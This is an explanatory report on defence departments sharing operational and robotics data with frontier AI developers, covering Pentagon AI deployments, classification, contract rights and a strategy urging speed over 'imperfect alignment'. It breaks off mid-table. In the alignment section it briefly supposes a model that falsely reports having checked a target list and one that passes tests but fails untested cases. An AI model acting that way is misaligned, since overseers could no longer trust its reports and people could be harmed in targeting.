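# Defence agencies and frontier AI: sharing data, speeding up robotics, and the security trade-offs

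## What defence departments hold and what AI developers need

Defence departments collect data that AI developers can get almost nowhere else, such as drone video, aircraft repair histories, vehicle logs, and records from depots and factories. The departments, in turn, want to use the developers' models. The two have worked together much more closely since 2025, above all in the United States, where the armed forces now use commercial AI models for office work, intelligence analysis and planning strikes. There is still no agreement on how much of its own data a defence department should let developers use, or on what terms.

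President Trump rebranded the Department of Defense (DOD) as the Department of War by executive order in 2025, though a formal change needs an act of Congress, and most people still call it the Pentagon. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that this followed a September order for federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which changed the terminology but not the technology.

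### Models, weights and training

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Familiar examples come from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude families. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

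Training sets a model's weights. In the first and largest stage, the developer has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to make the right word more likely. The resulting model can write fluently about helicopters in general because the text included public manuals and articles about them, but the text included few if any of an army's own helicopter repair reports. The army could then fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on a smaller and narrower collection, such as several hundred thousand depot reports, until the model gets good at naming the failed part from a mechanic's description of a noise.

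Fine-tuning changes the weights again, but inference, the everyday use of a finished model, does not. When a mechanic types in a fault and asks for the likely cause, the model computes an answer from that description and its existing weights.

For keeping secrets, the important distinction is between inference and training. A report that a mechanic enters during inference stays wherever the computer's operator stores it, and the operator can delete it. If the report was used in training, the model's weights may retain a trace of it, and anyone who copies the weights also copies that trace.

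### Classification and Impact Levels

The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much damage its disclosure would do. It restricts some of the most sensitive material further, as Sensitive Compartmented Information for intelligence and Special Access Programs for other closely held work. To see this material, a person needs a reason to know it as well as a clearance. The government also keeps some unclassified material from the public, such as the technical drawing of a vehicle part, which it calls controlled unclassified information. The military runs separate computer networks for different levels, including SIPRNet for secret information and JWICS for top secret information.

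Large AI models usually run in cloud data centres, for which the Pentagon has a further scale called Impact Levels. The *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from DISA, the Pentagon's information technology agency, defines them. Level 2 is for material approved for public release, and Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems. Level 6 is for classified information up to secret.

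Officials use "Level 7" for cloud systems that hold top secret and other highly sensitive data, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* explains it the same way. Yet the published scale has no such level, and the January 2025 edition of the guide stops at Level 6 (DOD, 2025). An earlier edition had a section on cloud services for data above secret, but the editors removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy" (*CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 "a semi-official term". An outsider therefore learns less from an announcement that a model will run at Level 7 than from one about Level 6, because the public guide does not set out what Level 7 requires.

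These levels all measure how well a computer system is protected, not whether the model running on it gives correct answers.

### The data a defence department holds

Two broad kinds of data matter here: operational data, which covers what forces do and observe, and physical data, which shows machines and people acting on objects in enough detail that a machine might learn the action from it.

| Data | What it contains | Kind |
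|---|---|---|
| Drone video | Footage of ground, vehicles and people, often with analysts' labels | Operational |
| Intelligence reports and battle assessments | Written judgements about an adversary, or about the effect of a strike | Operational |
| Maintenance records | Faults, parts replaced, hours in use | Operational |
| Supply, readiness and budget records | Stocks, the condition of units, spending | Operational |
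| Vehicle and robot logs | Position, speed, steering, joint angles, readings from cameras and lidar (laser ranging) | Physical |
| Factory and depot recordings | Video, force and machine readings from people and tools at work on parts | Physical |
| Simulation output | Computed battles, flights or movements | Either, depending on what the simulation imitates |

Whether a record counts as operational or physical data depends on what was recorded together. Drone video alone shows what lay below the aircraft. If the video is matched second by second to the pilot's control inputs, it also shows how a skilled person flew, which makes it physical data. A mechanic's written repair report is operational data, even though the repair itself is physical work, because nobody could learn from the report how hard to turn the wrench.

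Modern military vehicles can produce data that links sensor readings to actions. A company announcement in Soldier Systems' *Archive for the ‘AI / ML’ Category* (2026) describes an exercise on 19 November 2026 in which a Black Hawk helicopter, fitted with long-range lidar and an autopilot from Near Earth Autonomy, avoided obstacles, followed the terrain 300 feet above the ground and checked unprepared landing sites for slopes and hazards. A log of such a flight can pair what the sensors detected with the manoeuvres that followed.

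### Why robot data is scarce

Robot developers lack that pairing of perception and action. Many of them now build robot foundation models, which do for movement roughly what a language model does for text. The model takes in images from the robot's cameras, usually the current positions of its joints, and a plain-language instruction such as "put the filter back in its housing". It outputs motor commands that set the position of each joint and gripper over the next fraction of a second. The robot moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. These are called foundation models because developers train one model on many robots and tasks, hoping that it will then handle a new task with little extra training.

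To train such a model, a developer needs examples that combine images, an instruction, and the movements a competent operator made in response. Developers of language models could gather trillions of words from the internet at almost no cost per word because people had already written them for other reasons. People rarely have another reason to record the angles of their joints, so robot developers have to make their own data. They usually do this by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by hand, or through a headset and a wearable frame, while sensors record each movement. Each run through the task is called a demonstration.

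An (2026) estimates in *The Robotics Data Gap* that each rig costs $50,000 to $150,000 and that a worker produces fewer than 200 demonstrations a day. The article gives no source for either figure, and An has a commercial interest in the shortage as the head of Allston Labs, a robotics data infrastructure company. At 200 demonstrations a day and 250 working days a year, one worker could produce at most 50,000 a year, so producing a million in a year would take at least twenty workers. Giving twenty workers a rig each would cost $1 million to $3 million, plus wages.

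A well-funded company can afford that, so variety is probably a larger obstacle than the price of a demonstration. A million recordings of folding shorts contain very little about seating a fuel pump, and every new tool, material and room needs its own recordings. An similarly argues that no single country, including China, can gather the full diversity of data by itself.

China is trying hardest to collect robot training data. By An's count, more than 40 government-backed centres for training robots were set up there in 2025, with about 20 fully operational. One in Zigong, in Sichuan province, opened in January 2026 with capacity for three million data entries a year. An compares that capacity to the whole of Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, to which 22 institutions contributed. If an entry means one demonstration, sixty workers at the top rate An gives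 could produce three million in a year.

Developers also have cheaper methods. The firm Micro1 has contracted thousands of people in more than 50 countries, at $15 an hour, to film household chores with phones strapped to their heads. An objects that a phone captures how a fold looks but not the force and joint readings that distinguish a firm grip from a slip. Developers can also multiply real recordings by computer. Nvidia's software, for example, turns one captured motion into millions of variants. An replies that every variant derives from a real recording, and that no one can simulate friction or contact that no one has measured. This argument is more convincing for manual tasks than for walking, which legged robots have learned largely in simulation.

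A defence department looks like an attractive source of demonstrations for AI developers because it repairs thousands of kinds of machine, in all climates, with trained staff who follow set procedures. But much of what a repair depot has on file is likely to be paperwork about repairs. In many workshops, the department would have to install sensors and start recording before it could supply demonstrations.

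### Where the armed forces already use frontier models

Language models need no such preparation, and the Pentagon has deployed them quickly. Most of its staff use them through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 to service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, so staff may enter controlled unclassified information but not classified information. Staff therefore use them for office work. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, for example, is for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

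The number of AI users at the Pentagon has grown fast, but officials' counts are inconsistent. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, cited 80,000 users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 22 September James Mazol, a senior official in Michael's office, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the GenAI.mil portal and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Within two days, Graham (2026) reported another official's figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Weekly users cannot exceed total users, so either the officials count differently or Mazol's total was out of date. Michael had also described the 1.5 million in June as people "using AI every day", three times Mazol's estimate of daily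 users three months later, so the half million is the safer figure for habitual use.

It is less clear how much the portal helps these people. The Pentagon claims the portal has cut many tasks from months to days. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official with access who said they got as much done in twenty minutes at home with a privately paid Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to an inbox or other software.

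The Maven Smart System is used much closer to combat. The software company Palantir built it, and the Pentagon's AI office runs the programme. Maven combines separate streams of data so that a commander can see forces, sensor reports and possible targets on one screen. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field, use it. Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that commanders who once waited hours for a new satellite image now get one within minutes, with likely targets already marked. His office is adding data on readiness, supply chains and budgets, which would bring much of the data in the table above into a single system.

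Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a rise that Mazol ties to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) also quotes Stanley's claim that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley did not estimate how many the military would have struck without it. The Marine Corps is opening more accounts under a licence that took effect on 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

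Frontier models also run inside Maven. Anthropic's Claude was the first on the Pentagon's classified networks, through Palantir, but the Pentagon removed it because of a dispute over contract terms. Michael said in September 2026 that the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, and that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael is a party to the dispute and offered no test results.

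The replacements came through agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May 2026. The War Department lists eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They are to deploy their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". Several of them mainly supply chips or cloud computing rather than their own models. The agreements went further than the prototype contracts that the Pentagon had signed with four AI developers in the summer of 2025. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract at the time of the announcement while others were still settling details. The Pentagon gave no dates or prices.

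The May announcement covers deployment, or inference. It does not cover training a model on classified data, which is technically much harder to arrange. Mazol told the same September conference that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres for such training and needs its own secure computers, which are expensive and in short supply. The Pentagon has asked Congress to pay for more of them under a programme called AI Arsenal. Stanley nonetheless expects to customise commercial models with the department's own data.

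Whether the Pentagon and its counterparts abroad should do this widely, narrowly or hardly at all turns on five disputed questions:

1. Usefulness: does defence data make models and robots better than they would have become without it?
2. Acceleration: have defence agencies, as buyers and funders, sped up robotics and manufacturing?
3. Leakage: can a model learn from secret data without exposing it to people who should not see it?
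4. Control: who decides what a military model may be used for, the developer or the state?
5. The security of frontier work: does government involvement protect developers' weights and research from theft, or does it create new ways to lose them?

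## How a defence department can give AI developers access to its data

Suppose an army engineer company spends a month clearing lanes through minefields with a tracked robot. The robot's cameras record forty hours of video, and its computer logs its position, the angles of its arm and every command from the operator. A robotics developer would want all of this data because it pairs what the cameras recorded with what a trained operator did next. The data would also be useful to an enemy, because it shows which mines the robot missed, how long a lane takes to clear and where the army was working.

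A department could use this video with a developer in five ways. It could brief the developer's staff and give them test questions, run the developer's finished model over the video on a classified network, or clean part of the video and release it. It could also train a copy of the model on all of the video in a secure enclave (an isolated computing site accredited for classified data), or put the video into a national pool of robotics data. The table lists these routes roughly in order of how much they give the developer, from least to most. The Pentagon has discussed enclave training but not done it, and the pool is a think tank's proposal, so those two rows are partly guesswork.

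| Route | Who approves | What the department removes | Where the video sits | Who owns the weights | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings and test questions | The command that holds the video, under a contract | Everything except a description and some chosen frames | With the army, apart from the test frames | The developer | Its staff's knowledge and any test frames |
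| Inference on classified data | The officials who accredit the network, and the command | Nothing, but each user sees only what their clearance allows | A classified network | The developer | Nothing from the video |
| Cleaned dataset | Classification and release reviewers | Places, times, faces, unit names, the robot's failures | The developer's own computers | The developer | A permanent copy of the cleaned video |
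| Enclave training | The Pentagon | Possibly nothing | An accredited data centre | Not public | General lessons about training, if reviewers clear them |
| Pooled dataset | The department, then whoever runs the pool | Secrets, and other contributors' trade secrets | A trusted third party | Probably whoever trains the model | The weights, and any data its level of access allows |

### Getting the video out of the unit

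The video is first stored on a drive in a vehicle or on a brigade's server, and few people outside the brigade know it exists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed this problem in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He gave the armed services and other parts of the Pentagon 30 days to send the AI office catalogues of their data, at every classification level, with the means of accessing each item. A 2021 memorandum had already required such catalogues. Intelligence officials had the same 30 days to set up ways of using their own data.

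Hegseth also authorised the AI office to order the release of any Pentagon data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines. If the brigade refuses the office's request for the video, it has seven days to justify the refusal to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who must then resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary.

These rules make refusing access more trouble than granting it, but they help outside developers less than they seem to. A company engineer with a clearance and a Pentagon contract may well count as a cleared user, but the security guidelines still apply and would keep a secret video off the company's own servers. A secretary's memorandum also can't override export law or a manufacturer's contractual rights.

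Outsiders also find it harder than before to see who makes these decisions. The AI office's website now names only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. In November, Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent who runs the Maven programme.

The Pentagon wants to draw much of its data from a single source, the War Data Platform. The platform grew out of Advana, which the Pentagon launched in 2021 and which takes in records from more than 400 business systems, according to MeriTalk. Users kept adding applications to Advana until it became hard to maintain. Mapes said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that some of these tools were useful but did not serve the whole department. In January Hegseth split Advana into three programmes. The first builds the data layer, which puts records into standard formats so that any approved application can read them. The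 second serves the Pentagon's auditors, and the third sorts the remaining applications and moves them to the new platform.

Video from a military robot is unlikely to reach the Pentagon's data platform soon, and a developer with access would probably find the robot's repair bills there first. Hegseth wants the platform to cover fighting and intelligence, but the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) also gives priority to financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data, so that the Pentagon can pass an audit for fiscal year 2028.

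The platform has also had a difficult start. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) quotes one estimate that the Pentagon had cut the contract staff by 80% and that turnover was close to 60%. In July 2025 the Pentagon cancelled a planned $15 billion contract to expand Advana. A year later it hired Accenture Federal Services to integrate the new platform, for up to $821 million over five years (Edwards, 2026, *Accenture Federal Services Wins CDAO Task Order for WDP*). At least two former officials of the AI office now work for that company, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

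Auditors then found weak controls on Advana. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the AI office had given 26 of 29 privileged users access without accurate and complete request forms. The office had no effective way to monitor who was using Advana, and it did not check whether data from the source systems arrived accurate and complete. Its officials blamed staff turnover and shortages, and said they had not thought the federal security standard applied to every source system. Poor access control makes data theft easier, and an AI model trained on wrong repair records will learn the errors.

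### Briefings and test questions

At a minimum, a department can share a description of its problem. In the mine-clearing case, an engineer officer could tell the developer's staff where the robot struggles and give them two hundred still frames, each with the question "Where is the mine?" The army should withhold the answers, because a developer that trained its model on them would get a high score without making the model any better at finding mines. The questions and a score are enough for the developer to learn which kinds of image its model gets wrong and collect similar images elsewhere.

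In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four contracts provide for information sharing in both directions, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit.

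The companies may receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and possible uses, and on how they expect the technology to develop. They also comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of their future models and take part in tabletop exercises, in which staff act out a crisis. Google agreed to report on how adversaries use AI. Some of the briefings are classified.

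The documents show what the companies were allowed to receive, but not which datasets they actually received. The government has blacked out the descriptions of work that it later added to the contracts. One stated purpose was the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It is unclear from that wording whether the refinements stay in military prototypes or also reach the models that the companies sell to other customers.

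Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. They also have one when they advise the Pentagon on its strategy for adopting AI, because they will earn more if the Pentagon adopts a lot of it.

### Inference on classified data

With inference, the developer's model runs where the data is held and is not trained on that data. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains how this works for secret files.

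To use this method with the mine-clearing video, army staff would first load the clips into a secure library with descriptions of what each one shows. The library would index the descriptions by meaning, so a search for "waterlogged soil" would also find "mud". An officer planning the next operation could then ask which mines the robot tends to miss on wet ground. The software would search only the libraries the officer has clearance for and pass the best matches to a model on a secure server, which would use them to write an answer. Many such systems then delete the question and the answer.

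The developer does not receive the video. The system also preserves the rule that people see only the secrets they need. In German's example, an analyst who works on Iraq cannot extract the names of agents in Asia, because the library she searches does not contain them and the model never trained on them. By contrast, the company that runs an ordinary commercial chatbot might use an uploaded document for later training, or hold it temporarily where its own staff could see it.

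Several small companies do this work commercially. Unstructured converts government files into a searchable form, Arize AI checks the results for errors, and Ask Sage sells the user interface to 14,000 teams in 27 US agencies. Most of German's account of why agencies need retrieval comes from people who founded or run these companies, though a former CIA analyst at a think tank describes the same dilemma.

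Retrieval supplies a model with facts but does little to improve its skills. If the model has never learned to recognise a half-buried mine, adding more clips of such mines to the library may not help it much. Retrieval is also poorly suited to controlling a robot's arm, which needs a new command many times a second. Developers who want to improve how robots perform will therefore ask to train on the video.

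A developer can also learn through its employees. OpenAI's contract amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. An engineer who sees a model fail there cannot take the classified files home, but will remember what kind of task it failed at.

### Cleaned, unclassified datasets

If the army wants the developer to train on the developer's own computers, it has to turn the secret video into a version it is willing to lose control of. Reviewers would first decide which parts are classified and why. Editors would then remove coordinates, times, sound, faces and unit markings, and cut the clips that reveal a weakness. For a fully public release, the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review would check what was left. The developer then has a permanent copy that the army cannot take back, can train what it likes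 on it, and owns the resulting weights.

Cutting sensitive material from the footage can make it much less useful. A robot learns a great deal from examples of its own mistakes, but the clips in which it drives past a live mine are also the ones the army would least like an enemy to study. Removing the exact times can also separate the video from the log of the operator's commands, leaving the developer with forty hours of video and no matching actions. Editors can avoid this by replacing the real clock with one that starts at zero, provided that someone tells them the timing matters.

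Review is slow because people do it. The Pentagon has hundreds of officials who can make original classification decisions, and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for this work on 5 October 2026. Feinberg complained that the present procedures cause wrong classifications and trap "vital data in stovepipes". His order came nine months after Hegseth's rules on data access, which had evidently not solved the problem.

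The trial uses the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. Feinberg put the Air Force's top civilian official in charge and set a six-month deadline for a small first deployment. If the system works, it will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions, which determine how secret new information is. Officials did not tell Lawrence which AI models it runs on.

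Faster decisions could release a lot of harmless material. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter. But he also warned that an automated system could make mistakes faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from individually harmless releases. The second risk is especially high for training data because developers want so much of it. One clip of a robot on a muddy slope reveals little, but several hundred could show what kind of ground the army expects to fight on and how its engineers divide up the work.

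### Training inside a secure enclave

An enclave would let a model learn from the uncut video. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing this for generative AI. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the developer would supply a copy of its model to an accredited data centre, where the copy would train on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and the company's staff would see it only in rare cases, and only with a clearance.

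The official said that the Pentagon would first measure how well models do after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. This is sensible because if a model gains little from thousands of labelled satellite images, the Pentagon has less reason to risk secret ones. However, a disappointing result with satellite images would not show that models would also gain little from mine-clearing video.

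Training on the engineer company's footage would produce a new set of weights that might find mines better but might also retain traces of the video. The army would presumably have to classify those weights as highly as the footage, so the developer could not use them in a commercial product. The developer could keep only what reviewers cleared for release, perhaps the fact that a certain training method worked.

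The Decoder's account covers who owns the data but not who owns the weights of a model trained on it, which combine the developer's expensive original model with the Pentagon's secrets. The contract would have to settle who owns those weights before training began. When the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude from its classified networks in 2026, it could move the work to other companies' models, and Michael told Vincent in September that the move was about 90% complete. If the Pentagon had first spent months training Claude on classified files, it would have had to repeat that training on each replacement. It would also have to repeat the training for every new version, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release.

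The plan has advanced slowly since March. The May agreements with eight companies cover only deployment, and in September the Pentagon still didn't have enough secure computers for training on classified data. By early December, no one had publicly announced a frontier model trained on such data. Officials use "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, but a company can tune a model for government users without any government data. Ukraine has gone further and lets outside companies train models on its battlefield footage.

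### A pooled robotics dataset

Each of these arrangements ties one department to one developer. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has instead proposed a shared "data foundry" for robotics. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy* cites the shortage of robot data described earlier, and adds that China can compel its companies to share theirs, while American companies would have to be persuaded. SCSP therefore wants a trusted third party to collect industrial datasets from private companies and distribute them, with different levels of access, so that companies can share data before they have a product to sell. It suggests linking the foundry to a federal manufacturing institute.

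A defence department could also join, although SCSP had factories in mind and did not propose including military data. For example, the army might share a cleaned version of the mine-clearing video with all members and a fuller version only with vetted American companies. An excavator manufacturer might add logs of digging in clay. A robotics developer could then train on both, getting more varied data than either owner could offer alone.

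A company with the best data in its industry gives up more than it gets by joining a voluntary data pool, so the pool tends to attract companies with little to contribute. A defence department is in a better position to contribute first, because it does not sell robots and would gain from better ones whoever made them. SCSP does not discuss who would own models trained on the pool or who would be liable if a contributor's secrets leaked, and companies will want to know both before they share anything valuable.

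### Who else has a claim on the video

The robot's manufacturer may dispute the army's right to share the video. Under the Pentagon's standard contract terms, the right to share technical data about a product depends largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it may share the data as it likes. If the manufacturer paid, the government must mostly keep the data to itself. If both paid, the government may usually share the data only for government purposes for the first five years. During that time, the army could give the robot's control data to a developer building a military model, but not to one improving a warehouse robot for sale.

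A military robot's manufacturer has little claim to the pictures the robot takes of a minefield. It may have a stronger claim to the log of joint angles and motor commands, because the log can reveal how the manufacturer's software works. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon has usually sought rights to the data it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train users, but that these rights don't usually cover upgrades. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in 2006 that gaps in data rights had limited the services' maintenance plans for the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, among others. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to help its contracting officers avoid the same problem with AI. Teaching a robot new skills from its own logs looks much more like an upgrade than maintenance, so an older contract may well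 not allow it.

The manufacturer may also be collecting the data itself. Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *The Robot Is Not the Problem* describes this practice in pipelines, ports and other civilian sites. A customer hires an inspection robot and receives a list of defects. The manufacturer keeps everything else the robot recorded, trains its next model on it, and builds a detailed record of equipment and site layouts across an entire industry. Many service contracts require the customer to consent to this.

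A military robot on an isolated network cannot send its recordings to its manufacturer, but the manufacturer might still copy them during repairs. The Alliance advises customers to insist on owning everything the robot records, and to forbid the manufacturer from training on it without a limited, revocable licence. Revoking a licence does not remove what a model has already learned, so the Alliance also advises customers to negotiate what the manufacturer's models may retain when the contract ends. The American Security Robotics Act, which Senators Cotton and Schumer introduced in March 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying ground robots made by companies under the control of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, but it would not stop an American manufacturer from collecting the same data.

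Export law limits which of a developer's employees may see the data. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the main US rules on exporting military goods, cover the "technical data" needed to operate, repair or modify a listed military item. A log of how a robot's arm disarms a mine could qualify. Showing such data to a foreign citizen counts as an export, even within the United States, unless that person has US permanent residence or protected status such as asylum. AI companies employ many researchers on work visas, so a developer would need to get a licence for them or keep them off the project.

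The regulations make an exception for unclassified technical data that stays encrypted from end to end, which helps a company that wants to store the video in a commercial cloud. The exception does not help much with training, which normally requires decrypting the data. It is also unsettled whether the weights of a model trained on technical data are themselves technical data. The restriction ends once the Pentagon approves the video for public release, which is one reason a developer might prefer a smaller public dataset to a larger restricted one.

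Controlled unclassified information is a category between secret and public. If the army releases the video on those terms, the developer may hold it only on systems that meet a federal security standard, and may not publish it or share it with anyone who lacks a lawful government purpose for it. A company that trains its models on one large shared cluster would have to make the whole cluster meet that standard or set aside a separate cluster for the video.

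### The United Kingdom

The British Ministry of Defence has used several of the same routes under different contract rules. The first rule in its *Data Strategy for Defence* (2021) is to "exercise sovereignty over data", which includes being clear about who owns it. Who owns what a contractor makes depends on which standard condition the ministry puts in the contract. DEFCON 703 gives the ministry the intellectual property in the results, while DEFCON 705, which the ministry uses for research, leaves it with the contractor and gives the ministry rights of use. If a model's weights count as results, a British mine-finding model would belong to the ministry under DEFCON 703 and to the developer under DEFCON 705.

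In 2016 the ministry's research laboratory posted satellite images on the public competition website Kaggle and offered prizes for software that could identify buildings, crops and vehicles. The ministry prefers to bring software to its sensitive data rather than release the data. In September 2025 it signed a £400 million contract with Google for a cloud that is cut off from the public internet, so that its staff can use Google's AI tools while the ministry keeps control of the data.

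## The case for sharing widely and moving fast

The Pentagon's leaders think that AI developers and military users should get defence data unless an official can give a good reason to refuse. SCSP, robotics trade bodies and some AI companies support parts of this position, and several of them would profit from it. Hegseth argued for it most fully in the AI strategy that the Department of War issued in January 2026. The argument goes roughly like this:

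1. Military AI is a race, and the side that learns and deploys faster will win.
2. The United States has combat data that its rivals cannot copy.
3. That data goes to waste while it sits in separate offices.
4. Private companies lead the technology, so the data is worth most when their models can use it.
5. Moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfect models.

Access should therefore be the default, and anyone who refuses it should have to justify the refusal.

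The first four steps are mainly factual claims, and any of them could be wrong. The fifth compares two dangers, so it also depends on which failure a person would rather risk.

### Why the data should move

Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". The reasoning is that armed forces improve software by using it. Suppose an enemy starts covering its trucks with a new kind of netting, and the software that finds trucks in drone video begins to miss them. An army that can collect the missed images and retrain the software within a week has the problem for only about that long, but one that needs six months may fight the whole campaign with software that no longer works. So Hegseth wants feedback from troops within days, and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt.

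This step would fail if a lead in military AI did not last, for instance because rivals could copy each new method within months. Hegseth also does not say what would count as winning.

Hegseth lists combat data from two decades of military operations among America's main advantages and writes that "no other military can replicate" it. A rival can buy chips and hire researchers, but it cannot go back and fight those wars. China has not fought a major war since 1979.

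The claim is about the kind of data more than the amount. At a congressional hearing in 2023, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that China was ahead in collecting raw data, largely because of its mass surveillance. But he expected censorship and repression to spoil much of it, according to Gizmodo's *DoD Partners Call for Central Database for Training Military AI*. American combat records may be a poor guide to a war with China, because most of them come from campaigns against insurgents who had no air force and little jamming equipment. Russia and Ukraine have newer combat data.

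Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told the same hearing that "data is the ammunition in an AI war" and that much of the Pentagon's data was "being wasted every day". He estimated that the military generated 22 terabytes a day, equivalent to about 7,000 hours of high-definition video at 3 gigabytes an hour, and said the Pentagon lacked the systems to store and use it. Scale AI prepared data for AI developers, and the Pentagon had awarded it a $250 million contract the year before, so Wang had both expert knowledge of the problem and a commercial interest in the remedy.

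Data can be "wasted" in two ways. Some disappears because nobody stores it, and a central repository of the kind Wang proposed would fix that without any company seeing the contents. Other data is stored on a server that the people who need it cannot reach. Hegseth was mainly concerned with the second problem, and wrote that the data advantage is "meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it". He left open whether "our developers" includes outside companies. Both complaints assume that the data would improve something if people used it.

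On who leads the technology, Hegseth points to the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. The Pentagon cannot realistically build its own frontier model at that pace, so it has to combine its data with models that others have built. It could send the data to the companies or bring their models to the data. Someone could accept all five steps and still want the Pentagon only to run finished models on its classified networks. A supporter of training models on the data also has to show that doing so adds enough to justify the extra exposure.

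The Pentagon would also depend less on the companies if it could train a freely downloadable model in its own data centres and come close to the best commercial results.

### What "imperfect alignment" asks readers to accept

In the most disputed sentence of his strategy, Hegseth tells officials that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the extent to which a model does what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned model might report that it had checked a list of targets when it had not. Hegseth does not define the word, which officials also use to mean agreement between offices, so the sentence may be partly about bureaucracy. But the technical meaning is more natural in an AI strategy.

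On that reading, readers have to take a lot on trust, because Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk. He also doesn't distinguish between uses, so the same answer applies to a model that drafts travel orders and to one that proposes targets. His position makes most sense if the Pentagon can fix a bad model after deploying it more easily than it can make up lost time.

A supporter can still make a good case for deploying an imperfect model, because the people who would otherwise do the work usually make mistakes too. Suppose analysts watching drone video miss 15 of every 100 enemy vehicles, but only 8 with the help of a new model. With six more months of work, the developer could reduce this to 5. If the army waits, its analysts will keep missing 15 of every 100 during those six months, and soldiers may die as a result. The army would do better to deploy the model now and replace it when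 the improved version is ready.

This defence works when someone has measured the errors. It is weaker for alignment, because a model might behave well in every test and then badly in a situation nobody tested. The army would then be weighing the known harm of delay against the unknown harm of failure. Supporters reply that a fast-moving enemy also creates unknown harm, and that nobody can put off a war until testing is finished.

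Hegseth's strategy sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive the Pentagon's internal requirements but not those set by statute. He also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". This instruction may change more decisions than the board does, because commanders in wartime routinely accept dangers they would refuse in peacetime.

### The seven projects

Hegseth chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show the rest of the Pentagon how fast it should work. Each has a single leader, who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and the technology chief. All seven had to give users a first demonstration within six months, by early July 2026. Several involve AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software.

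| Project | Aim | Data it would probably need |
|---|---|---|
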